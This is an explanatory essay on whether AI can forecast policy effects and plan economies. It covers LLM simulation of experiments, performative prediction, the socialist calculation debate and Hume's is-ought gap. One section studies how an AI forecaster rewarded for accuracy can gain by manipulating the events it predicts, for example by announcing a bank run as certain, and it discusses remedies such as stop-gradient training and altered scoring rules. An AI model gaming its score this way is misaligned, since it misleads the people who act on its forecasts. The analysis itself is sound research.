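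In 2024, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported that GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects in 70 American survey experiments. The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, by Ashokkumar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in July 2026 and covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. It also did well on studies that were still unpublished when its training data ended, so its accuracy did not come only from memorized results.

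But GPT-4 overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, which says human forecasters overestimated them too. A correlation does not reveal this, because a model that exactly doubled every effect would still correlate perfectly with the true effects. A government that relied on such a model to compare benefits with costs would spend money on policies that were not worth it.

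Most messages in such experiments change people's answers only slightly, so predictions can easily look accurate. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed 156 of the effects. They counted a prediction as a match if the evidence indicated that it was within 0.2 standard deviations of the human result. GPT-4 matched 58 effects. Predicting no effect every time would have matched 72, including 42 of the 58 that GPT-4 matched.

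GPT-4 had still learned something, because it matched 16 effects that the forecast of zero missed, and a simulation that ignored the messages would be expected to match only one or two of those. Its exaggeration was also regular enough to correct. Shao and colleagues rescaled its predictions for each experiment using the results of the others, and the squared error of the predictions went from 10% to 66% lower than that of always predicting zero.

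Newer models do not necessarily overestimate effects as GPT-4 does. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the strongest models of September 2026, simulate two experiments that told people how many others supported action on climate change. The information shifted real participants' beliefs about social norms by 0.351 standard deviations, but simulated participants' beliefs by only 0.065. Halving this prediction, as one might to correct GPT-4's, would make it less accurate.

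### Realistic answers can give the wrong effect

A government usually wants to simulate a policy because it has no experiment on that policy, so it can't check the simulation against experimental results. It can check whether the simulated people answer ordinary questions as real people do, but a good match is weak evidence that the simulation predicts the policy's effect correctly.

Suppose real people's average support for a carbon tax is 60 out of 100, and rises to 62 after they read a leaflet. One simulation gives 50 and 52, so its answers are ten points too low, but it gets the leaflet's effect exactly right. Another gives 60 and 68. Its answers are much closer to the real ones, but the effect is four times as large as it should be.

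*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows that this happens in practice. Li and Ji had three language models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate. The models' answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points out of 100, close to the 23 to 24 points for two simple statistical formulas. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the formulas. Across countries, the correlation between the error in the answers and the error in the effects was only 0.10.

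Trying to make the answers more realistic could even make the estimated treatment effects worse. Li and Ji gave the models examples of how similar people had answered. This produced the most realistic answers of any method they tested, but it increased the error in the estimated treatment effects in eight of nine cases. In the worst case, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

The errors were larger for what people did than for what they believed or supported. Among real participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was only 0.11. In one model's simulation it was 0.39, so the simulated people's actions matched their beliefs much more closely than real people's do. When Li and Ji rewrote some of the messages to argue the opposite, that model's predictions for beliefs and policy support generally moved in the right direction, but its predictions for action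 showed no consistent pattern.

Li and Ji used small, inexpensive models that were already old by 2026, and the statistical formulas had an advantage because they were fitted to real participants' data. Their numbers are therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do. Their main point applies to any model, because a simulation can be realistic on average and still be wrong about a difference.

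### Which policies can a simulation test?

Language models are best at predicting how a short text affects people's attitudes when researchers ask about those attitudes straight away. Many questions that governments have are of this kind, such as how to word a public health message. Ashokkumar and colleagues got weaker results on 15 very large studies with 606 effects, some of them from field experiments, though GPT-4 still matched the combined forecasts of experts. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) cites evidence that models predict poorly in some economic field experiments that involve gender, ethnicity or social norms. Madden also warns that simulated answers vary too little, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

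Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments, which improved the models' simulations of studies they had not seen. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* explores another approach, combining a model's predictions with human data. For example, researchers can run a small experiment, measure the model's prediction errors, and use them to correct its predictions for a larger group.

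Simulating a change in the rules is harder, because people learn from experience and respond to one another. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) had copies of twelve models play games that economists have often tested on people. In one game, four players repeatedly decide how much to pay into a shared fund. Of the eleven models with results, eight matched people's average contribution in the first round, but none did in the last.

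He also ran a nearly direct test of the Lucas critique. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other refuses, both normally get nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the second player received 40 points for refusing. A player who wanted more points should then have refused offers below 40. Only one of the twelve models moved the lowest offer it would accept to the right level. Two moved theirs part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction.

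This compares the models' choices with the most profitable one, which real people might not have made either. The models were also small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The model that adapted correctly was the only one trained to reason step by step, so the leading models of 2026 may well do better, but one success is weak evidence of that.

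## What happens when a forecast changes what it forecasts?

When people act on a public forecast, they can make it come true or stop it from coming true. A bank can fail because somebody predicts that it will, whereas predicting a storm does not change its course. A forecaster can often allow for people's reactions and still publish an accurate probability. It is harder to decide what to publish when several forecasts would each prove accurate if published but lead to different futures, because accuracy then gives no reason to choose one over another.

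This problem hardly arises in the tests of AI forecasters described earlier. For example, a bot's forecast of Tesla's deliveries doesn't affect how many cars Tesla delivers. But people react more to forecasts they trust, so the problem will probably grow if governments and traders come to rely on AI.

### Can a public forecast be accurate?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. The economist Ludwig von Mises gives an example in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. If people hear in May that a boom will not end in a crash before December, they will try to sell before then, and the boom will end early.

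A forecaster could correct the forecast to allow for this reaction, but people would react to the corrected forecast too, and so on endlessly. Morgenstern illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to choose one station, Holmes should choose another.

Two papers replied in 1954, one on prices by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and one on election forecasts by Herbert Simon. They argued that some forecast can still come true after publication. Suppose a health ministry publishes a probability p that vaccines will run short next winter, and manufacturers make more vaccine when the forecast is more alarming. The true probability of a shortage is then

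0.8 − 0.5p.

If the ministry publishes 80%, the true probability falls to 40%. If it then corrects the forecast to 40%, the true probability rises to 60%. Further corrections give 50%, 55% and 52.5%, each change half the size of the one before, and they settle at 53.3%. That forecast is self-consistent, meaning it equals the true probability once people have reacted to it. The ministry could also find it by solving p = 0.8 − 0.5p.

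In general, let R(p) be the true probability of an event after someone publishes a forecast of p. A forecast of 0% cannot be too high, and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true probability jump, then some forecast from 0% to 100% must be exactly right. In *Reflexive Prediction*, a later reply to a critic, Grunberg and Modigliani say that the endless corrections had originally led people to think that correct public prediction might be impossible.

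Their theorem proves that a self-consistent forecast exists, but Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know R to find it. R depends on how far people will believe the forecast. If manufacturers reacted only half as strongly, for example, the true probability would be 0.8 − 0.25p and the right forecast would be 64%. The forecaster needs to know less in Palacio-Vera's own model, where people learn from their mistakes and many do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. In that model, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it.

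The continuity condition can also fail. Suppose the ministry buys emergency stocks only when the forecast is 50% or more, and buying them cuts the risk of a shortage from 90% to 10%. Then no single number is correct. Such thresholds are common. For example, Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that school counsellors often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cut-off. Even without thresholds, a correct forecast may not exist. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that this can happen in otherwise well-behaved model economies unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

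### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

Some situations have more than one self-consistent forecast. Suppose a bank's depositors stay calm if the published probability of a run is below 50%, which makes the true probability 10%. If the published probability is 50% or more, many rush to withdraw their money, which makes the true probability 90%.

A forecast of a 10% chance of a run is accurate once published, and so is a forecast of 90%. Both also have an expected Brier score of 0.09. The 10% forecast scores 0.81 if there is a run and 0.01 if there isn't, so its expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, and the calculation for 90% gives the same result. Since the two forecasts are equally accurate, whoever publishes one of them is choosing how likely a run will be.

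A forecast can influence the outcome without anyone intending it. Imagine a system that forecasts the chance of runs at many similar banks and keeps adjusting its forecast to match how often runs occur. It will settle at 10% if it starts at 40%, and at 90% if it starts at 60%. Its record will be equally good in both cases, and nobody could tell from it that the other forecast was also possible.

This is a problem for the division of labour in which AI predicts and people choose the goals. A government that asks only for an accurate forecast may also get a decision about what will happen. The argument about goals still holds, since accuracy gives no reason to prefer a solvent bank to a failed one. Almost everyone prefers the solvent bank anyway. But suppose voters flock to whichever party the forecast favours. There could then be one accurate forecast that favours the left and another that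 favours the right, so a forecaster could not stay neutral just by being accurate.

If R is continuous, two forecasts can both be self-consistent only if, somewhere between them, a small increase in the forecast raises the true probability by at least as much. When people react more weakly than that, or in the opposite direction to the forecast, as the vaccine manufacturers did, only one forecast is self-consistent, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose.

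### Stable and best-scoring predictions

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues brought this problem into machine learning under the name performative prediction, meaning a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts. The earlier economists had mostly considered a single public forecast, but a machine-learning model often makes a separate prediction for each person. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model predicts that a borrower will probably default. The bank then charges a higher interest rate, which can cause the default. Here the prediction plays the role of the policy change in the Lucas critique.

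Perdomo and his colleagues distinguished two standards for a good model. Write Risk(f, g) for the average error of model f on the outcomes that occur when people use model g. A model s is stable if no other model has a lower error on the outcomes that s produces:

Risk(s, s) ≤ Risk(f, s) for every model f.

A model b is performatively optimal, or best-scoring, if no other model does better when each is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce:

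Risk(b, b) ≤ Risk(f, f) for every model f.

Developers who regularly retrain a model on new data tend to reach a stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions. The vaccine forecasts converged for the same reason. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they generate never gives anyone a reason to change them. The best-scoring model is harder to find because developers can't see what would have happened if they had used a different one.

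A stable model can do serious harm without appearing to make mistakes. Fybish and Susnjak describe a model that wrongly predicts that a patient will die. Doctors then withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient dies, and the hospital records a correct prediction. Retraining on that record makes the model more confident that similar patients will die. Retraining can also cause the opposite error. If a model predicts that patients will probably return to hospital and extra care then keeps them well, retraining on that outcome can make the model underestimate the risk for similar patients.

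### A calibrated forecast can be a bad one

Perdomo has since proved that forecasters can always learn to make calibrated predictions of events their predictions influence, even when R jumps. In his method, the forecaster checks whether past forecasts near each possible value were too high or too low, and publishes a value at which those errors cancel out. After many rounds, the forecaster makes each new prediction using a rule picked at random from those used in earlier rounds. The forecasts can be calibrated within many chosen groups of people as well as overall.

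The result holds only if outcomes lie within a fixed range, forecasts affect only the outcome and not the characteristics the model uses to predict it, and people keep responding in the same way while the forecaster learns. The forecasts may also have to be partly random. The guaranteed limit on the error falls with the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes about four times as many. That is practical for predicting which pupils will drop out of school, but much less so for predicting financial crises.

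The ministry with the 50% threshold could solve its problem by randomly publishing 49.9% half the time and 50% the other half. Shortages would follow 90% of the first forecasts and 10% of the second, so overall they would occur half the time. The forecasts would then be almost perfectly calibrated, but they would give hospitals almost no information.

Perdomo's own example is more troubling because much better forecasts exist. In it, the true probability is one percentage point above any forecast of 50% or less, and one percentage point below any higher forecast. A calibrated forecaster has to mix forecasts of 50% with forecasts just above it, for an expected Brier score of about 0.25, close to the worst that any forecast could get. Publishing 0% would make the true probability 1%, and publishing 100% would make it 99%. Either forecast would have an expected score of about 0.01. Calibration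 therefore keeps forecasts near 50%, while the Brier score favors either extreme, but neither standard measures whether the event should happen.

### Rewarding accuracy can reward manipulation

When forecasts don't influence events, a forecaster that maximizes its expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, will report what it believes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this doesn't always hold when forecasts do influence events. For every strictly proper score, there are cases in which the only self-consistent forecast, meaning one that matches the forecaster's beliefs once it has been made, is not the best-scoring one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how events respond, the two almost never coincide.

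The reason is visible in the formula for the expected Brier score. If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, it equals

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures inaccuracy, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. An honest forecaster can reduce only the first. A forecaster that can influence q can also reduce the second by pushing the event towards 0% or 100%, and it may accept some inaccuracy to do so. A reader of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that this could explain human overconfidence, since confidently predicting success may make it more likely.

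Three examples show how much the size of the gap can vary:

| True probability after publishing p | Self-consistent forecasts | Best-scoring forecast | True probability after that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 − 0.5p (vaccine shortage) | 53.3% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| 0.36 + 0.4p (event moves towards the forecast) | 60% | 80% | 68% |
| p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) (bank run) | 10%, 60%, 90% | 100% | 94.6% |

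The second row uses a model from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022), in which the true probability moves partway towards the published forecast. The last row is a smoother version of Oesterheld and colleagues' bank run example. A forecaster optimising only its Brier score would announce that the run was certain. Its expected score would be 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%.

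These are worst cases in that they assume the forecaster knows how people will react and accounts for this when choosing what to publish. Many training methods do not reward that. Oesterheld and colleagues found that repeated retraining and prediction markets lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or nearly so. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, propose training an AI system in a way that ignores its influence on events. This removes the reward for manipulation, but when several forecasts are self-consistent, something still has to determine which one the system reaches.

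### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep forecasts from the people they affect. Secrecy works well for testing a forecaster, but it makes the forecasts much less useful. A secret forecast doesn't warn depositors, and anyone who sees it can profit at their expense. If only a regulator sees it, the regulator's response can still change the outcome. Hospitals can similarly withhold the treatment a model recommends from some patients to learn what would have happened without it, but Fybish and Susnjak note that this raises ethical problems.

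Conditional forecasts separate prediction from goal-setting more clearly. The forecaster might report a 10% chance of a bank run if the central bank guarantees deposits and a 90% chance if it doesn't, and leave the decision to the central bank. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) applies the same idea to the forecast itself, treating the use of a predictive model as an intervention with its own effect on the outcome. But if a model always makes the same prediction for similar people, developers can't use the data to separate the prediction's effect from the effect of the characteristics it was based on. They could vary some predictions at random, but they would then knowingly give some people worse predictions.

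A forecaster that wants a good score can also manipulate conditional forecasts. Only the forecast for the action taken can be checked, so the forecaster gains by making the most predictable option look best. Publishing a conditional forecast can also affect the outcome. News that a bank run is 90% likely without a guarantee could start the run before the central bank has decided whether to offer one.

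Changing how forecasts are scored helps in some cases. For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues designed scores that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one, if the forecaster's influence is limited. They proved that this is impossible with three or more outcomes, so the method can't be used for many questions about elections and prices. Chan suggests paying forecasters a fixed fee whatever the outcome and penalising them when an audit finds that they misreported. Auditors would need an independent way to recognise a false probability, and it is unclear how anyone would penalise an AI system.

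A different approach is to state the goal openly. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, point out that the formula used to score predictions can reward good outcomes as well as accuracy. In the first bank example, even a tiny penalty for runs would favour the 10% forecast. Fybish and Susnjak report the philosopher Donal Khosrowi's objection that letting values shape a model can undermine its credibility. Depositors who think a forecast is meant to calm them may stop believing it. This objection is weaker if the forecaster uses values only to choose between equally accurate forecasts, because depositors could then check that the published probability was right.

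### How large are these effects?

Researchers have worked out much more of the mathematics than they have measured in practice. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5–10%, but those figures come from an invented setting and provide little evidence about real forecasts.

Elections are the most familiar case, but researchers disagree about how polls affect voters. Polls may attract voters to the leading party (a bandwagon effect) or to the one that is behind (an underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues say in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published work differs on how strong each effect is. According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, which studies a period when voting was spread over several days, researchers still dispute which effect normally prevails. In a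 survey experiment on Americans, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls, but the experiment did not measure actual votes.

Some evidence comes from medicine and education. Fybish and Susnjak cite research in which self-fulfilling decisions about resuscitation affected whether patients survived, but don't say by how much. Perdomo and colleagues evaluated Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out. They found that it may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but could not rule out that it had no effect.

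Even a small effect on individual voters could matter in a close election. Suppose a candidate's expected share of the vote in a two-way race is 50%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. One more point of expected vote share would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 69%. If publishing a 69% chance of winning instead of 50% gained the candidate that extra point, whichever forecast was published would be accurate.

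## Could AI know enough to plan an economy?

AI could make an economic plan much easier to calculate and the data for it somewhat easier to get. It helps least when people don't know what they want until they have to choose, or until somebody invents it. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a central authority could run an economy without markets. In a chapter excerpted in Mises Daily's *Socialist Calculation*, the economist Friedrich Hayek defined planning as an authority prescribing how much to produce, how to produce it or what prices to charge.

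### How a supermarket plans its bread

Large firms already plan in this sense. The American retailer Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its computers were writing each store's restocking orders, and managers at headquarters decided what every store would sell (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*).

Suppose a supermarket's computer has to decide how many loaves to send to one shop. A loaf costs £1 and sells for £3, and the shop throws away whatever it doesn't sell. The computer forecasts that customers will want between 100 and 400 loaves, with every number equally likely. An extra loaf earns £2 if it sells and loses £1 if it doesn't, so it is worth sending if its chance of selling is above one in three. The chance falls to about one in three at the 300th loaf, so the computer sends 300.

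Better AI could narrow the forecast and reduce wasted bread. But the computer can turn a forecast into an order only because the firm wants profit and prices measure how bad an empty shelf is compared with a wasted loaf. Without prices, someone has to make that comparison. With the same forecast, the shop should get about 373 loaves if turning a customer away is ten times as bad as wasting a loaf, but 200 if it is half as bad.

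### Mises and the missing prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist government could not make such calculations for a whole economy, even if it knew what it wanted. He wrote that planners can easily see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and can decide whether they prefer the wine to 500 hectolitres of oil. The hard part is finding the cheapest way to produce what they choose.

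His example was a new railway. It would save fuel and labour on every journey, but building it would use up iron, coal and machines. Engineers can estimate all these quantities, but they can't add tonnes of iron to hours of work without a common unit. In a market economy, prices provide that unit, because buyers who want the iron for different purposes bid against each other. If the state owns every mine and factory, nobody trades iron, coal or machines, so they have no market price. Without those prices, even a planner with perfect forecasts of the railway's physical effects could not tell whether it was worth building.

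Walmart buys its goods and lorries in markets, so it does not refute this argument. Mises argued similarly that the state-owned firms of his day could calculate because private firms surrounded them. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) describes how the economist Murray Rothbard extended the point by arguing that a firm needs an outside market for every kind of capital good it uses, so no single firm could take over the whole economy and still calculate.

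Davidson's historical evidence for this is weaker. During a downturn in 1924, General Motors headquarters discovered that it had no reliable figures on sales of its own cars. The company's president, Alfred Sloan, set up a system of dealer reports and hired an outside firm to supply data on new registrations. A defender of planning could use this example just as well, because headquarters got the outside information it needed by collecting more data.

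Planners could also start with the prices of an earlier market economy. But according to a later version of Mises's argument, published by Econlib, these would soon be out of date, and a planner in 1949 would have little use for the prices of 1900.

### Lange's computer

In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. Suppose a planning board sets the price of flour at 50p a kilo. Bakers ask for 900 tonnes and mills offer 600, so the board raises the price to 70p. Bakers now want 700 tonnes and mills offer 800, so the board lowers it again. It stops at 65p, where bakers want 750 tonnes and mills offer the same amount.

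In 1967 Lange wrote that a computer could solve all the equations for planning an economy in less than a second, and he called the market a pre-electronic computing device. He conceded that some economic problems might be too large for any computer. That concession matters less as computers improve. In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, Fernández-Villaverde (2020) rejects AI planning but allows that machine learning might eventually handle the calculation.

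Lange also proposed that planners use shadow prices. The shadow price of a resource is how much one more unit of it would improve the objective. If another tonne of steel would add £800 to national income and another tonne of flour £500, those are their shadow prices. Mises had accepted that planners might value a machine in a similar way, by working out which needs would go unmet without it, but he denied that they could express such values as a money price. An objective function provides the common unit that he thought was missing.

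This answers Mises only if someone supplies the objective function. Lange wrote that the calculation begins "after setting up an objective function", and his example was the largest possible increase in national income over some period. If the objective were instead to have as few hungry people as possible, flour might have a higher shadow price than steel. The planners would also have to say how much of each good was worth giving up for every other, which takes more than ranking one quantity of wine against one quantity of oil. Their answer would change with how much people already had. Lange could leave much of this to shoppers, because he expected socialist countries to go on selling consumer goods in markets.

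### Hayek and scattered knowledge

Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* shifted the debate from calculation to information. He wrote that if planners had all the relevant information, including everyone's preferences and the available resources, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic" (quoted in Pałka 2020, *Algorithmic Central Planning*). But no single mind ever has all this information. One person knows that a lorry will travel half empty tomorrow, and another knows of some surplus stock. Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't put it into words. Hayek also applied his argument to goals, writing of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

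Prices let people act on what others know without being told it. In Hayek's example, which Acemoglu (2023) retells, tin becomes scarce and its price rises. Users of tin then economise without needing to know why it is scarce. The same would happen with the bread. If flour became scarce and a loaf cost £2 to make, an extra loaf would earn £1 if it sold and lose £2 if it didn't. The computer would cut its order from 300 to 200, whether the harvest had failed or somebody had found a better use for wheat.

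### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local and tacit knowledge into data that can be shared, and it lets headquarters process far more of that data. Their model shows when each change should move control to the centre.

In a hypothetical café chain, two local managers and a headquarters first decide who will own the ovens. Then each manager puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they bargain over the earnings, and each person's share depends partly on what they could earn without the others. A manager who owns her ovens could leave and still run a café, so she gains more from her effort. If headquarters owns all the ovens, it can coordinate their use, which may make everyone's effort more productive.

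Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on effort, and let α be the share of a manager's return that she could get on her own. Apart from a term that is the same in both cases, a manager's incentive is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the ovens and 1/6 + α/2 if she does. Headquarters' own incentive is always at least as strong under central ownership. Central ownership is therefore certain to be more efficient if

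λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could get 20% of the return alone, coordination would have to raise the return by more than 60%.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig include Hayek's point by assuming that an oven earns nothing unless someone with the local knowledge is involved. If only the manager can hold that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing from owning the oven, so the manager should own it. Once AI can record the knowledge and send it to headquarters, the formula above applies again.

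Headquarters may also be unable to keep track of every café. If there are N cafés and it can process information about only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With 100 cafés and α at 20%, coordination must multiply the return by more than 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 cafés, but by only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

The model explains well why AI might lead to larger firms whose local managers have less independence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support it with examples such as Mrs. Fields, a cookie company that used a computer system in the 1980s to tell stores when to mix dough and hand out free samples. They also point out that the market share of the four largest American retailers has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This increase is weak evidence about AI, because it began long before modern AI and mergers also contribute to concentration.

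Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that AI learns common patterns better than rare cases and predicts unusual tastes poorly. They also point out that a rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. They expect most such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

The model has a larger gap when applied to a whole economy, because it takes the value of what the cafés produce as given. That is reasonable for a café chain, which can count what customers pay. A planner who had abolished markets would need another way to decide what the coffee was worth. The model is therefore an answer to much of Hayek's argument about knowledge of means, but not to his argument about ends.

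### Would the data be good enough?

In *The AI Calculation Debate*, Sunstein (2024) expects AI to lack enough data even for prediction. He argues that no AI could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, because of missing data, not randomness. Her success depended on a vast number of factors, including how people influenced each other. He considers this dispute the same in important respects as the old one about socialism.

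But a planner rarely has to predict years in advance who will become a star. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, Sunstein accepts that a powerful AI with rich data might give an accurate range of probabilities even for a complex system. The supermarket needed only a range, and a record company can press more copies once the first ones sell. His argument is stronger for decisions that take years to reverse, such as building a factory for a product nobody has bought yet. Investors can't predict those outcomes reliably either, but in a market many investors make different guesses, and the bad guesses lose money. A planner could imitate this by funding rival projects, if it was willing to close the ones that failed.

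People may also have reasons to hide what they know. Fernández-Villaverde considers this the most serious obstacle, and illustrates it with his own economics department at the University of Pennsylvania. Each year a central planner assigns courses to about 32 teachers, based on their requests. The calculation takes a couple of hours with a spreadsheet. But a teacher who wouldn't much mind teaching a large course on a new subject gets nothing extra for it, so they ask for a small course on an old subject.

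The department could ask teachers to state a price for each course. A teacher who suspected that his colleagues disliked the large course would then overstate his price for it. He might even disguise his real preferences from the day he was hired. Fernández-Villaverde concludes that machine learning will never solve this problem, however much data it has.

That is probably too strong. A planner doesn't need to ask a shop manager how much bread people buy if it can read the till receipts, and an AI system that could watch every lecture would learn something about how well people teach. Fernández-Villaverde allows in a footnote that some set of rules might make it in the teachers' interest to be honest, though he doubts this would work for larger problems. But people who know that a record will determine their workload or budget have a reason to distort it. More capable AI may detect more of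 this distortion, but it could also help people do it.

Some data cannot be collected. Fernández-Villaverde counts only 292 quarters of good data on the American economy between 1947 and 2019, and the economy has changed greatly since the earlier ones. He estimates that a complex network needs about ten million examples. That requirement is less of a barrier now that language models bring general knowledge to a new task, but no model can increase the number of real financial crises available to learn from.

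### Who would control the plan?

A planner with good information could still do terrible things. Acemoglu's example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had enough information to avoid the famine, but used that information to take as much grain as he could. With a better computer, Stalin would have pursued the same objective. Acemoglu also worries that in market economies, a few companies that develop AI could end up controlling much of the information people receive. He thinks keeping knowledge and power dispersed may therefore require regulation, which Hayek's followers have usually opposed.

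Some socialists want the public to control the economy's goals. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* describes a design by Aaron Benanav in which the public and investment boards set the criteria, firms and technical associations apply them, and technology is only an instrument. This is close to the common view that AI should predict while people choose. The essay objects that AI does not quite fit that role, and notes that companies train language models on cheaply collected text and tune them to sound plausible. Those choices could affect the advice the boards receive, although a public body could train its own models.

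### Wants that form in the act of choosing

The most optimistic answer to Hayek is that AI could know both people's goals and their circumstances. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's claim that AI "can embody the preferences and knowledge of many or even all humans", which assumes that the preferences already exist.

The economist Lynne Kiesling argues that people's knowledge of what they would pay for something sometimes comes into being only when they have to choose. In an example that Davidson quotes, she asks what someone would pay for a can of grapefruit sparkling water. Most people couldn't say. They find out at an airport, where a can costs $1.99 and the drinking fountain is free, or at a café on a hot day after a five-mile walk, where it costs $1.49.

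Her example leaves open the possibility that a computer could predict the choice. A model trained on the choices of thousands of hot walkers at that café might predict the next walker's choice better than the walker could. Davidson accepts that AI could forecast higher demand for cold drinks on certain days. But those forecasts would rely on data from earlier purchases at real prices, so a planner who abolished the market would lose the source of that data. The planner could replace some of it by running experiments in which people spent a fixed budget, but that would bring back a small market.

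New products are harder to plan for because there are no earlier purchases to learn from. Reason's *Not Even Artificial Intelligence Can Make Central Planning Work* argues that no computer will know how consumers will respond to them. Davidson adds that AI learns from past data, while entrepreneurs look forward. This overstates the difference, since entrepreneurs have also learned only from the past, and many of their products fail. An AI system could also propose new products, and a planner could test them in a few towns.

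A test still requires a measure of success. In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, Kiesling quotes Stephen Phelan's remark that "Humans tell the AI what to care about", and concludes that AI cannot do economic calculation without human input. Even if she is right, that input could come from votes or surveys instead of a market. Votes and surveys have their own problems, but markets aren't neutral either, because they give more weight to what richer people want.

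Lange wrote that investment often creates new wants, as when the television industry created the demand for television sets. A planner therefore can't choose between such investments just by measuring existing wants. A country that invests in television will probably end up with people who want to watch it, while one that invests in concert halls may end up with people who want to keep their concerts. Either plan could satisfy the wants it created, just as either of the two bank-run forecasts could prove accurate. Even a planner who foresaw both results perfectly would need a reason to prefer one set of wants to the other.

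## Can a goal be derived from facts and forecasts?

No forecast, however accurate, logically implies what anyone should aim for. AI could still do much of the work of choosing goals. Most goals that governments argue about are means to something else, so a computer could work them out. AI might also learn final goals by observing people, or predict what people would want after more thought. But someone must first supply at least one value, and the result can depend heavily on it. In one climate calculation, the values of two leading economists give answers that differ by a factor of more than 25.

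### Hume's gap

The argument against deriving a final goal from forecasts has two premises. The first is that forecasts, including conditional ones, are purely factual. The second is that purely factual claims don't imply any claim about what ought to be the case. This premise comes from David Hume, who complained in 1740 that writers on morality kept moving from "is" to "ought". He could not see how an "ought" could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* summarizes this as "No-Ought-From-Is". To call something a final goal is to claim that people ought to pursue it for its own sake, so if both premises are true, no forecast implies one.

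The second premise follows from how deduction works. A valid deduction can't provide information about a subject its premises never mention. Rainfall records alone imply nothing about share prices or about what a mayor ought to do. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior found some apparent exceptions. For example, "it will rain tomorrow" implies "it will rain tomorrow or the mayor ought to resign". But it also implies "it will rain tomorrow or the mayor ought to stay", so neither conclusion shows what the mayor ought to do.

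The philosopher John Searle offered a more serious counterexample in 1964. Jones tells Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." Jones has therefore made a promise, which puts him under an obligation, so he ought to pay. By the same reasoning, a goal for climate policy follows from the fact that governments signed the Paris Agreement, which commits them to keeping global warming well below 2°C. The usual objection is that Searle relies on an unstated rule that people should keep their promises. An anthropologist could fully describe a society's customs of promising without thinking that anyone ought to follow them. Even if Searle is right, his method produces goals only where people have already made commitments.

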